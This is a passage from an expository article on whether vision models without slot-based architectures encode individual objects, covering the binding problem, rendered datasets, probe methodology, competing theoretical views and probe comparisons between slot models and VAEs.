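# Object information in the representations of models without object-centric architecture

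## What it means for a model to encode an object

A computer vision model turns an image into numbers, called its internal representation, and uses only those numbers in its later computations. Some models have an architecture that divides the representation into slots, a small set of vectors that can each hold one object in the scene. Researchers call the study of these models object-centric learning. Most vision models have no component designed to separate objects. These generic models compress images, classify photographs, predict video or generate pictures. Researchers disagree about whether they still encode individual objects, with the colour, shape and position of each, and about whether this depends on the architecture, the data or the training objective.

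### The binding problem

A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the features red, blue, square, and circle. The same list fits a scene with a blue square and a red circle, because it does not link each color to a shape. This ambiguity is the binding problem. A representation of several objects has to encode which features belong together, as well as which features are present. The problem does not arise with a single object, since every feature must belong to it.

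Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the binding problem to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. They also describe its long history in neuroscience, where the puzzle is how the brain joins signals about colour, shape and motion that it processes in different places. Current AI systems also make binding errors. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, mention image generators that put sunglasses and a sun hat on both a dog and a cat.

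A list of objects removes the ambiguity. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of list and use them to define a formal measure of how much binding information a representation holds. With eight colours and eight shapes, the feature list has 16 entries and the object list has 64, one for every pairing. The object list determines the feature list, but not the other way round.

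A network could in principle keep a separate unit for each of the 64 pairings. The number of units would then multiply with every new attribute, and the representations of the red square and the red circle would have nothing in common. Greff and colleagues therefore ask for object representations that are separate, so that the features of different objects do not interfere, and that share a common format, so that the network can compare any two objects. Even the object list fails when the scene has two identical red squares. Telling apart two objects of the same category is called individuation, and only position can distinguish exact duplicates.

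### Scenes whose contents are known

To find out whether a model associates red with the square, a researcher has to know what the image contains. People must outline and label the objects in photographs by hand. A program that renders a scene selects the objects before drawing them, so their outlines and labels are already known.

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) created CLEVR, the most widely used collection, to test systems that answer questions about pictures. For each of its 100,000 images, a program picks three to ten objects at random from three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, places them so that none intersect and all are at least partly visible, and renders the result in 3D. Because the choices are random, guessing gets an object's colour right about one time in eight and its shape about one time in three. Later researchers added masks that record which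 pixels belong to each object.

Multi-dSprites is flatter and simpler. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2022) describes images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing two to five coloured ellipses, squares or hearts, which may overlap, on a plain grey background.

*Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) presents MOVi, five video datasets of increasing difficulty generated with a physics simulator and a renderer. MOVi-A has simple solids like those in CLEVR. MOVi-C adds scanned household objects and real backgrounds, and MOVi-E has a moving camera and up to 23 objects, most of them at rest. The software exports masks, depth, the motion of every pixel and the path of every object. Rendered videos can still be hard to segment. SAVi, a slot model for video, scored 82.0% at recovering the object masks in MOVi-A but 2.7% in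 MOVi-E, on a scale where random grouping scores about zero.

Rendered scenes also have a drawback. Dittadi and colleagues point out that in their datasets the properties of an object are independent of one another and of the other objects. This makes the test clean, because a model cannot infer an object's shape from its colour, but it also removes regularities of real scenes, such as mugs standing on tables. A model might use such regularities to find objects, or might rely on them instead of finding objects.

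### One vector, a grid or a set of slots

Models store a scene in three main formats. One is the scene vector, a single vector for the whole image. For CLEVR scenes of up to six objects, Dittadi and colleagues gave their generic models a vector of 448 numbers, 64 for each of the seven slots in the slot models. None of these numbers is assigned to a particular object in advance.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches and keeps one vector, called a patch token, for each. Li and colleagues used images of 518 by 518 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 37 rows of 37 tokens, or 1,369 in total. Many vision transformers also keep a summary token, a scene vector that collects information from the whole image.

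The grid separates places, which partly separates objects. In their survey of binding, Greff and colleagues even count the positions of such a grid as "spatial slots". But if the red square covers forty patches, forty tokens share it, and when it moves across the image, a different forty represent it. The tokens therefore also need to indicate which patches lie on the same object.

A slot model represents an image with a few vectors, called slots, typically one more than the largest number of objects to leave room for the background. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known mechanism for filling them. The slots start from random values. In each round, the module computes a match score *M<sub>ij</sub>* between image location *i* and slot *j*, and gives the slot the share exp(*M<sub>ij</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*M<sub>il</sub>*)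 of that location, where the sum runs over the slots. The shares of one location add up to one, so increasing one slot's share reduces the others'. The module then updates each slot using the average of the image features, weighted by the slot's shares. After three rounds, different slots usually represent different objects. All slots use the same parameters, so any slot can represent any object. A decoder draws each slot separately and combines the drawings into the full image, and the model is trained to reduce the error of that reconstruction.

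The competition between slots for image features affects how well they separate objects. On CLEVR scenes of up to six objects, Slot Attention scored 98.8% for agreement with the true masks. When Locatello and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network that maps the image features to the same kind of output vectors, the score fell to 60.4%.

### The generic models

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a scene vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a small region of possible vectors instead of a single point, and its training also penalises regions that differ from a fixed standard distribution. Both models must retain the information needed to rebuild the pixels, but neither training objective refers to objects.

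Contrastive learning trains a model to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured versions, and dissimilar vectors for different photographs. The model does not have to reconstruct the photograph, so its representation can lose information that the alterations change, such as exact colour.

The vision transformer is an architecture that engineers train in many ways. In each layer, tokens exchange information through attention: the network computes a score for every pair of tokens, and the score sets how much one token takes from the other. Three training objectives recur in the research on objects:

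- DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher is a running average of the student's own earlier weights. DINOv2, its successor, adds a task at the level of single patches.
- CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder, so that the vector of an image lands close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions.
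- MAE, short for masked autoencoder, hides most of the patches and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels from the rest.

Engineers also train the same architecture on category labels, usually from the ImageNet photograph collection. Li and colleagues suggest why some of these objectives should favour objects. Different crops in DINO often contain the same object, so features that persist across crops help with the training task. A caption such as "the red car" links all the patches of the car to the same name. These explanations are conjectures, and the paper calls for further analysis of how training objectives lead to binding.

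A video predictor takes several frames and produces the next one, as pixels or as a compressed code. Objects tend to move as wholes, so a representation that represents each one separately could make prediction easier, but training isn't guaranteed to produce such a representation.

A diffusion model generates images or video by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures and the network learns to estimate that noise. The network has no single code for the scene, so researchers examine the activity of its layers at chosen steps.

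### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a model whose weights stay frozen. To test whether the model encodes colour, they run several thousand rendered scenes through it, record the activation vectors, train the probe to predict the true colours from them, and score it on scenes left out of its training. The method and the debate about its pitfalls developed mainly in research on language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that debate.

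A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector **x** and converts it to a probability: σ(**w**·**x** + *b*), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A quadratic probe also multiplies numbers with one another. The difference is large when a probe predicts how two vectors are related. A same-object probe takes two patch tokens **x** and **y** and predicts whether the patches lie on one object, a relation Li and colleagues call IsSameObject. Its linear form is σ(**w**·**x** + **w**·**y** + *b*), and its quadratic form is σ(**x**ᵀ*M***y** + *b*), with a learned matrix *M*.

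Suppose one number in each token is +1 on the red square and −1 on the blue circle. The sum of this number over two patches is +2 or −2 if they belong to the same object and 0 if they belong to different objects. The linear probe can only apply one cut-off to the sum, so it must get some pairs wrong. The quadratic probe can use the product, which is +1 for every same-object pair and −1 for every other pair, so it classifies them all correctly. Attention scores are also products of two tokens, so the model's next layer could in principle use information in quadratic form.

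High accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest is a trivial baseline, the score of a predictor that ignores the image. In the photographs that Li and colleagues used, 72.6% of patch pairs lie on different objects, so a predictor that always answers "different" is right that often.

The right baseline is less obvious when a probe must list every object from a scene vector. The probe's answers come in no particular order, so an algorithm has to match them with the true objects before scoring. Dittadi and colleagues noticed that a fixed, varied set of guesses can score well this way, because the algorithm can pair most of the guesses with a reasonably similar object. They therefore trained the best possible constant set of guesses and used it as the baseline for their models.

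A second control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network still preserves much of the information in the image, and Belinkov reports several studies in which probes decoded significant information from random features. Only the difference in probe performance between the trained and untrained networks is evidence about the effect of training.

The remaining worry is that the probe learns the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this in language models by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with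 one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have relied mostly on memorisation.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object that control tasks do not resemble language, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, always has one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy falls substantially when a random model replaces the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution.

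The idea is also awkward to apply to images, which have no fixed vocabulary. Huang and colleagues instead guard against memorisation by ensuring that no test image contains the full set of colours and shapes from any training image, so a probe cannot succeed by recalling scenes.

### Four things "encodes objects" can mean

The weakest claim is that the information is recoverable, meaning that some decoder, however large, could determine from the representation that the square is red. Raw pixels pass this test. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Testing recoverability is useful when the model has compressed the image and may have discarded information, and a large probe is right for this test. If the probe fails, the result is hard to interpret, because the probe may be too weak or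 have too little data.

A stronger claim is that the information is easy to read, meaning that a small probe can learn to extract it from a modest number of examples. A large probe cannot test this claim. Dittadi and colleagues drew this distinction when they judged object properties "present but less easily accessible" in the scene vectors of VAEs than in slots. Ease depends on the kind of probe. In the example above, a quadratic probe can easily read the same-object number, but a linear probe cannot read it at all.

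Information can be easy to read without being arranged object by object. A linear probe might recover the colours of a square and a circle from a scene vector even though every number in the vector depends on both objects. A representation is arranged by object if each object has its own part of it, or its own directions within it, so that changing one object leaves the code for the others unchanged. Researchers test for this by altering one object. When Dittadi and colleagues gave a single object an unfamiliar colour, shape or texture, the properties of the other objects remained about as readable as before in slot models.

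The last claim is that the model uses the information to perform its task. A probe cannot establish this, since it is a separate network with its own task. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model had learned. Researchers usually test the claim by removing or scrambling the information and checking whether the model performs worse. Results from language models are mixed. In one study that Belinkov reviews, changing the activity along directions that a probe had found improved a model's grammar on hard sentences, but in another, removing properties that probes recovered with high accuracy did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

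Such an intervention is an ablation, and it works only if it disrupts the intended information and leaves the rest intact. Li and colleagues took the part of each token that encodes binding, meaning which patches belong to the same object, and shuffled it between patches in a DINOv2 model. Both the training loss and the model's ability to outline objects got worse. As they state, the experiment assumes that their probe cleanly separates binding from features in each token. If the split is not clean, the shuffle also scrambles colour and texture, and the model would get worse whether or not it uses binding.

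## Three views on where object structure comes from

Slot models separate objects because their designers gave them a slot for each one. Researchers hold three views about models without slots. The built-in view is that separate object representations require an architecture that imposes them. The convergence view is that capable models of many designs learn to represent objects because the data are structured around objects. The training-objective view is that what a model is trained to do matters more than its architecture. The views overlap, and some researchers argue for parts of more than one.

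### The built-in view and the superposition catastrophe

Greff and colleagues make the fullest case for built-in structure in their survey. They argue that the architecture and trained weights of an ordinary network largely fix the route information takes, so the network cannot combine features in a new way for each new scene. They regard this as the root cause of its failures to generalise.

Their main illustration is the superposition catastrophe. For example, in a network with four units, for red, blue, square and circle in that order, a red square produces the code (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle produces (0, 1, 0, 1). If the network represents a scene by adding the codes of its objects, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The two scenes have the same representation, so no probe of any size can tell them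 apart.

Using hundreds of learned units instead of four does not help if the code keeps this form. Suppose each colour has a vector **c**, each shape has a vector **s**, and an object's code is the sum of its colour and shape vectors. Both scenes then have the code **c**<sub>red</sub> + **c**<sub>blue</sub> + **s**<sub>square</sub> + **s**<sub>circle</sub>.

One remedy is to use slots, which give each object its own copy of the four units, so that the first scene becomes (1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1). A plain network could also learn separate units for each object, but Greff and colleagues object that its "red" for one object would then have nothing in common with its "red" for the other. Slots avoid this by using the same weights for every object.

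Greff and colleagues review another remedy that doesn't need slots, tensor product representations, which multiply each object's code by a second vector that marks its role in the scene. With the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), the network stores the sum and difference of the two object codes. The sum is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both scenes, but the difference is (1, −1, 1, −1) for the red square and blue circle, and (−1, 1, 1, −1) for the blue square and red circle. Adding the difference to the sum and halving the result gives the first object's code, and subtracting it and halving gives the second. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same scheme produces ordinary slots.

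Every number in the sum-and-difference code depends on both objects, yet the code preserves which colour goes with which shape. The superposition catastrophe therefore rules out one kind of code, but a generic model could in principle learn another. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that others have proposed ways for plain networks to avoid the problem, but they find none that meets all their requirements. They also cite an experiment in which plain recurrent networks trained to remember several objects fell back on units dedicated to single items.

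The rest of their case is based on observed failures. Image classifiers relied on texture more than shape, and agents that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Features that looked like object detectors often detected a texture that usually accompanies the object. These experiments date from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about models trained since then on far larger datasets.

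The argument also applies less directly to transformers than to scene vectors. Greff and colleagues themselves list self-attention models among the networks with general-purpose slots, because a transformer keeps many vectors in a common format and combines them according to their content. Li and colleagues cite cognitive scientists who still doubt that vision transformers can bind features, partly because these models lack recurrence, the repeated processing by which a brain might refine its grouping of a scene. Li and colleagues reply that a model can learn to bind without such a mechanism, since attention can group patches, and position codes mark where each patch lies.

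Greff and colleagues, who hold the built-in view, want the architecture to supply a format for objects and unsupervised learning to discover which objects there are. They think objects vary too much for labelled examples to cover. Like others who hold this view, they do not want designers to specify the objects.

### Why fitting the data does not settle the code

Research on disentangled codes provides a mathematical argument for built-in structure. In such a code, changing one factor of an image, such as the size of a shape, changes only one number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning from images alone cannot guarantee a disentangled code. For any two or more independent factors **z** with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which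 *f*(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**, although each component of *f*(**z**) depends on every factor.

A rotation shows how this works. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> be the horizontal position of a square and *z*<sub>2</sub> that of a circle, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Then *u*<sub>1</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. For any decoder that draws the scene from *z*, another decoder can take *u*, undo the rotation and draw the same scene. Both decoders generate the same images with the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But moving the square changes only one number in *z* and both numbers in *u*. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would alter, such as uniform ones, by using other functions in place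 of the rotation.

The rotated code retains all the information, and a linear probe can still read either shape's position from it, since undoing a rotation takes only weighted sums. The data don't determine whether the code is arranged by object. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect probes to fail on generic models, although a more complicated *f* could make the information harder to read.

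Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven image collections, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They conclude that learning disentangled codes may still be possible, but that it requires an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that the theorem doesn't account for and that leads some models to the disentangled solution.

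### Conditions that guarantee one object per slot

For objects, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, identify a bias that is enough. They describe a scene of *K* objects by *K* vectors **z**<sub>1</sub>, …, **z**<sub>*K*</sub> of *M* numbers each, and treat the image as a smooth, invertible function **f** of all of them. They make two assumptions about how the pixels depend on the objects:

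- Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one object. If *I*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of pixels that respond to small changes in **z**<sub>*k*</sub>, then *I*<sub>*k*</sub> and *I*<sub>*j*</sub> have no pixel in common for any two different objects. The sets can change as the objects move.
- Irreducibility means that the pixels of one object share information however one divides them. Let **J**<sub>*S*</sub> be the matrix that records how the pixels in group *S* respond to each number in **z**. For every division of an object's pixels into groups *S* and *S*′, the rank of **J**<sub>*S*∪*S*′</sub> must be smaller than the rank of **J**<sub>*S*</sub> plus the rank of **J**<sub>*S*′</sub>.

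The rank counts the independent ways in which a group of pixels can change. Suppose a square is described by its horizontal position, vertical position and brightness. If the upper half responds to all three in distinguishable ways, its rank is 3. The lower half and the whole square also have rank 3, so the rank of the whole is less than the sum of the ranks of its halves. If a circle has three numbers of its own, the square and circle together have rank 6, which is the sum of their separate ranks. By this criterion, the two halves of the square belong together, but the square and the circle do not.

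The model's encoder and decoder must also be smooth and invert each other exactly, each decoded pixel must depend on at most one slot, and the code must have the same number of dimensions as the true description of the scene. Brady and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, each slot holds all the information about one object and none about any other. The order of the slots and the way each encodes its object can vary.

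The proof relies on the code's limited capacity. If one slot held everything needed to draw pixels from two objects, the code would have too little room left for the rest of the scene, and the encoder would no longer be invertible. If the information for one of those pixels were spread over several slots, the decoder would violate compositionality. Compositionality also excludes the rotated code, in which the pixels of the square depend on both *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>. The theorem does not assume that objects are independent, so it still applies when cups appear mostly on tables.

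Brady and colleagues measure violations of compositionality by multiplying each pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another, then adding up the products over all pixels and pairs of slots. They trained 180 small models on artificial data with two, three or five slots. The models with both a low reconstruction error and a low value of this measure recovered the true slots. The same relation tended to hold when they trained Slot Attention and two other object-centric models on images of two to four simple shapes. These models had more dimensions than the theorem allows, and their slots also carried some information about other objects.

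Parts of real images violate the theorem's assumptions. A pixel that shows a red ball through green glass depends on two objects, as does a pixel in a reflection, and pixels at the edge of an overlap cause a similar problem. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, but Brady and colleagues only conjecture that they are also necessary. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an ordinary autoencoder whose decoder mixes all the numbers in its scene vector will separate objects, nor does it show that the autoencoder will fail.

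The result only partly supports the built-in view. It assumes data in which objects already have the right structure, and the compositional decoder can come from a training penalty instead of the architecture, though the designer still has to divide the code into slots before applying the penalty. A follow-up, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023), proves that autoencoders with suitable decoders also handle new combinations of familiar objects if training keeps the encoder and decoder consistent with each other.

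### The convergence view and natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, partly to work out whether AI systems will learn human concepts. For Wentworth, an abstraction summarises the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away, and this summary can be small compared with the world it describes. He hypothesises that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of cognitive system "converge to approximately the same abstract concepts".

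His 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* illustrates the argument with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about its trees, but nothing in it specifically represents a tree. However, many trained neural networks with different architectures and datasets have a single neuron or a simple direction in their activity that responds to trees. Wentworth attributes this to noise, which wipes out most details, such as the positions of individual molecules, before they can affect anything far away. A system with limited capacity can therefore predict distant events from the summary "tree" and discard the rest.

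In a rendered video, the exact pattern of highlights on a ball has little effect on what happens elsewhere or later, while its position, speed and size matter a lot. A generic model with limited capacity should therefore develop a simple code for those properties if its task requires predictions over some distance in space or time. The argument gives much less reason to expect such a code in a model that has room for every pixel, or in one that can do its task from neighbouring pixels alone. It also needs an extra step to show that a model represents individual objects, because a neuron that responds to trees is evidence of a category and may respond in the same way to one tree or to five.

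The most detailed published criticism is *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023). It separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions, which it calls universality, from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions as redundant information. Information is redundant if many parts of a system reveal it. For instance, any small patch of a spinning gear reveals how fast the gear turns, but patches far from a particular atom don't reveal that atom's speed. Any patch of a red square also reveals the square's colour. Brady and colleagues use a similar intuition when they require the parts of one object to share information.

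Chan, Lang and Jenner raise several objections that apply directly to object representations. One is that the theory describes which information a system has, but not how the system encodes it. Their example is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader. Two models could therefore have the same abstraction in the mathematical sense, even if only one had it in a form that a probe, or the model itself, could use.

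They also show that redundancy depends on how one describes the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a point, each particle's position gives information about the other's. The redundancy disappears if one instead describes the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. This is nearly the change of coordinates from the square-and-circle example, and it raises the same difficulty, because the theory requires a prior choice of variables and does not supply one.

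As of 2023, no theorem implied universality, and Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the evidence from trained networks was mixed. They cite experiments in which networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even with the same architecture and data order. They still regard some version of the hypothesis as plausible and think experiments will probably have to settle the question.

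Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later made one part of this more precise in *Natural Latents*. They consider two ideal learners that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They give conditions that guarantee one learner's variables are a function of the other's, and prove that the result still holds under small errors in those conditions. That function may still be too hard to compute, so the objection about encoding remains.

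### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In a related proposal from machine learning, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that perform many tasks. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best of those that remain, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

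Huh and colleagues derive what models would converge on in one idealised case, that of contrastive learners that judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best representation makes the similarity of observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information, log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. If images and text each preserve all the information about the underlying events, learners trained on either arrive at the same similarities. Pointwise mutual information had already been used to find objects. Greff and colleagues describe a segmentation method that groups pixels by it.

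Huh and colleagues tested for convergence by comparing 78 vision models. For each image, they listed the images that each of two models treats as most similar to it, then measured the overlap between the two lists. Models that did well on many visual tasks agreed with one another more than weaker models did. Agreement between vision and language models was higher for more capable models but reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high.

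Critics have questioned both the measurement and its interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity holds only for this nearest-neighbour measure. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent agreement reflects chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the explanation, arguing that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation that models could converge to.

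A more basic limitation for studying object representations is that the measure compares whole images. Strong agreement between models would show that they share a representation, but not that it separates objects. For example, two models that store only a list of the colours and shapes present could agree perfectly about which images are similar, yet neither would distinguish a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle.

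Li and colleagues argue for convergence more specifically, on the grounds that knowing which patches belong to the same object should help a model with prediction. In an example from Greff and colleagues, something hides part of a balloon in front of a forest. The visible part of the balloon is a good guide to the hidden part, but the trees are not, so a model filling in the hidden region would benefit from relying on the balloon's patches. Both camps therefore accept that objects are useful for prediction, but they disagree about whether ordinary training is enough to make a model exploit this.

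### The training-objective view

Li and colleagues found that the same-object signal was much weaker in MAE than in vision transformers trained with DINO, CLIP or category labels. MAE is trained to fill in missing patches, so it should be among the best at grouping patches by object if the usefulness of objects for prediction were enough to produce object structure. Li and colleagues conclude that particular training objectives produce the ability to bind. Saanum and colleagues (2024) also attribute a key role to the objective, in their case next-frame prediction, when models without slots separate objects in video.

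The reasoning behind this view is that training preserves and organises information only as far as it helps with the task. A network can often fill in a small hidden patch by continuing the surrounding texture, without representing the whole object. DINO trains a network to match two crops of a photograph, and representing an object that appears in both is more useful for that task. The objects in the data are the same for both tasks, and the architecture can be too.

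The view that the training objective determines whether a model separates objects conflicts with part of the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues count MAE among the objectives that encourage convergence, because each random choice of hidden patches amounts to a different task. They expect larger models to become more alike even when their objectives differ. If the objective determines whether a model separates objects, the gap between MAE and DINO should persist as both grow.

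The comparison by Li and colleagues cannot fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the models also learned from different image datasets. It also doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant, since all the models were transformers and attention may have been necessary in every case. Separating these influences requires some experiments that change only the objective and others that change only the architecture.

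### What the presence or absence of object information would show

A single generic model that separates objects is enough to refute the claim that slots are necessary, but only for the sense of "separates" that the experiment tested. Showing that object information can be recovered is not enough, because all three views imply this for any autoencoder that reconstructs a scene accurately. The built-in view, as Greff and colleagues state it, concerns representations that keep objects apart, describe them in a common format and extend to unfamiliar combinations of features. A probe that reads object colours from a scene vector leaves much of this untested.

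Finding object information in one model is not enough to decide between the convergence and training-objective views. Similar results across many architectures and objectives would make convergence more likely, but if the result changes when only the objective changes, the objective is the better explanation. In each case, the trained model has to score higher than an untrained copy.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the probe may have been too weak or the model too small. The convergence view applies to capable learners, so its holders can attribute almost any failure to a lack of capability. A failure counts against the view mainly when the model does well on the task it was trained on and larger versions still do not separate objects. Holders of the built-in view can similarly dismiss each success as a surface regularity. Both views are easier to test if researchers decide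 in advance what score, on what kind of unfamiliar scene, would count as success.

Slots do not guarantee separation either, as SAVi's failure on MOVi-E shows, even if it turns out that some kinds of separation require them.

### Other ways people put objects into a model

Object structure in models without slots, such as DINO and CLIP, may come from the way people frame, label and caption images as much as from the structure of the visible world. Photographers tend to place one main object near the centre of the frame, so two random crops of a photograph often show parts of the same thing. Category labels usually name the dominant object, as Li and colleagues note for ImageNet, and captions name several. Huh and colleagues raise the broader concern that researchers often aim for systems that behave like people, which could push models towards human-like representations even if others would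 work.

Rendered scenes don't depend on a photographer's choices, but a programmer chose to build them out of separate solids. Success on these scenes shows that a model can find objects when the data consist of them. Researchers can learn how much the training procedure contributes by using the same rendered images and varying the crops or removing the labels.

Human judgment also enters through the labels used to train a supervised probe. Li and colleagues trained their same-object probe on photographs in which people had marked the objects, so it learned to divide scenes as those people did. Its success shows that this division can be read from the tokens, but other divisions might be equally readable. Greff and colleagues stress that there is no agreed definition of an object. The walls and windows of a house are objects too, and a stack of chairs may be one object to someone moving furniture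 but several to someone counting seats. A probe trained to group patches by window might work as well as one trained to group them by house.

Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If two kinds of thing cause the same internal state, it is unclear whether the state represents one of them or "one or the other". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the statistical comparisons behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot settle such cases. A probe's results are ambiguous in the same way when patches of one object are also close together and similar in colour.

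Researchers can reduce the probe's influence by letting the model's activity determine the categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) did this for language models. The method trains a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question by first sorting the examples into unlabelled subclasses. Some of the resulting groups matched familiar categories, such as names of people. Others did not, such as separate groups for large and small numbers. For images, the nearest equivalent is to cluster patch tokens without labels and compare the clusters with the true objects.

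### Where the views disagree about evidence

The views imply different expectations about generic models on several testable points. The expectations below follow from each view's reasoning, but its proponents have not stated all of them.

| Point to decide | Built-in view | Convergence view | Training-objective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing images from a small scene vector | The code mixes the objects | Compression favours a simple code for each object | Reconstruction gives little reason to separate them |
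| Changing only the training objective | Separation stays poor without slots | Differences shrink as models grow | Large differences remain |
| The source of a same-object signal | Mostly nearness and similar texture | The object itself | The object itself, if the task rewards grouping |
| Unfamiliar pairings of colour and shape | Frequent binding errors | Few errors in capable models | Few errors if training required the pairings |
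| An object that disappears behind another | The model loses track of it | The model keeps it, because it affects later frames | The model keeps it only if its task depends on it |
| Adding slots to pretrained features | A clear improvement | Little improvement for capable models | An improvement where training left objects mixed |

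## Reading object attributes from the single code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder that reconstructs a scene accurately must keep the colour, shape and position of every object somewhere in its scene vector. It is less clear how hard those attributes are to read, and whether slots make this easier. To compare the two kinds of model, Dittadi and colleagues trained four slot models and two plain VAEs on five collections of rendered scenes. They used ten random seeds per collection for each slot model and five for each VAE, for a total of 250 models.

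The slot models include Slot Attention; MONet and GENESIS, which fill their slots one after another; and SPACE, which ties each foreground slot to a place in a grid. The two VAEs differ only in their decoders. One decoder expands the scene vector into an image through convolutional layers. The other, a broadcast decoder, first copies the vector to every cell of a small grid and adds the cell's coordinates.

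Four of the datasets have attribute labels: CLEVR, Multi-dSprites, Tetrominoes and Shapestacks. Tetrominoes images show three Tetris pieces on a black background, and Shapestacks images show towers of two to six blocks, cylinders and balls. The Tetris pieces come in six colours and 19 shapes, counting each orientation as a separate shape. The probes ranged from linear models to networks with three hidden layers of 256 units. Each was trained on 10,000 images and tested on 2,000 others. The score is accuracy for categories such as colour and *R*² for numbers such as position. An *R*² of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

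### Matching guesses to objects

In a slot-based model, all slots share a format, so researchers can apply the same small probe to each slot to predict all the attributes of one object. Any slot can hold any object, so they do not know in advance which prediction describes which object. An algorithm therefore compares every prediction with every true object and finds the pairing with the smallest total error.

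Suppose the scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and the probe predicts "blue square" and "red square". Pairing "blue square" with the red square and "red square" with the blue circle gives three wrong attributes. The opposite pairing gives only one, the shape of the circle, so the algorithm chooses that pairing and the probe scores three out of four.

One probe has to read the whole scene vector and output the attributes of all the objects, because the vector isn't divided into parts to which a shared probe could apply. Researchers then split the output into one guess per object. For CLEVR, Dittadi and colleagues split it into seven guesses, to match the seven slots. The input and output are both seven times as long as for a single slot of 64 numbers, so a linear probe has 49 times as many weights.

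They paired these guesses with objects in two ways. Loss matching chooses the pairing with the smallest error, as for slots. Deterministic matching sorts the true objects by a fixed rule, for example red before blue and, within a colour, square before circle. The first guess must describe the first object in that order, and so on. This fixes the pairing, but the probe has to learn to sort.

### What a constant guess can score

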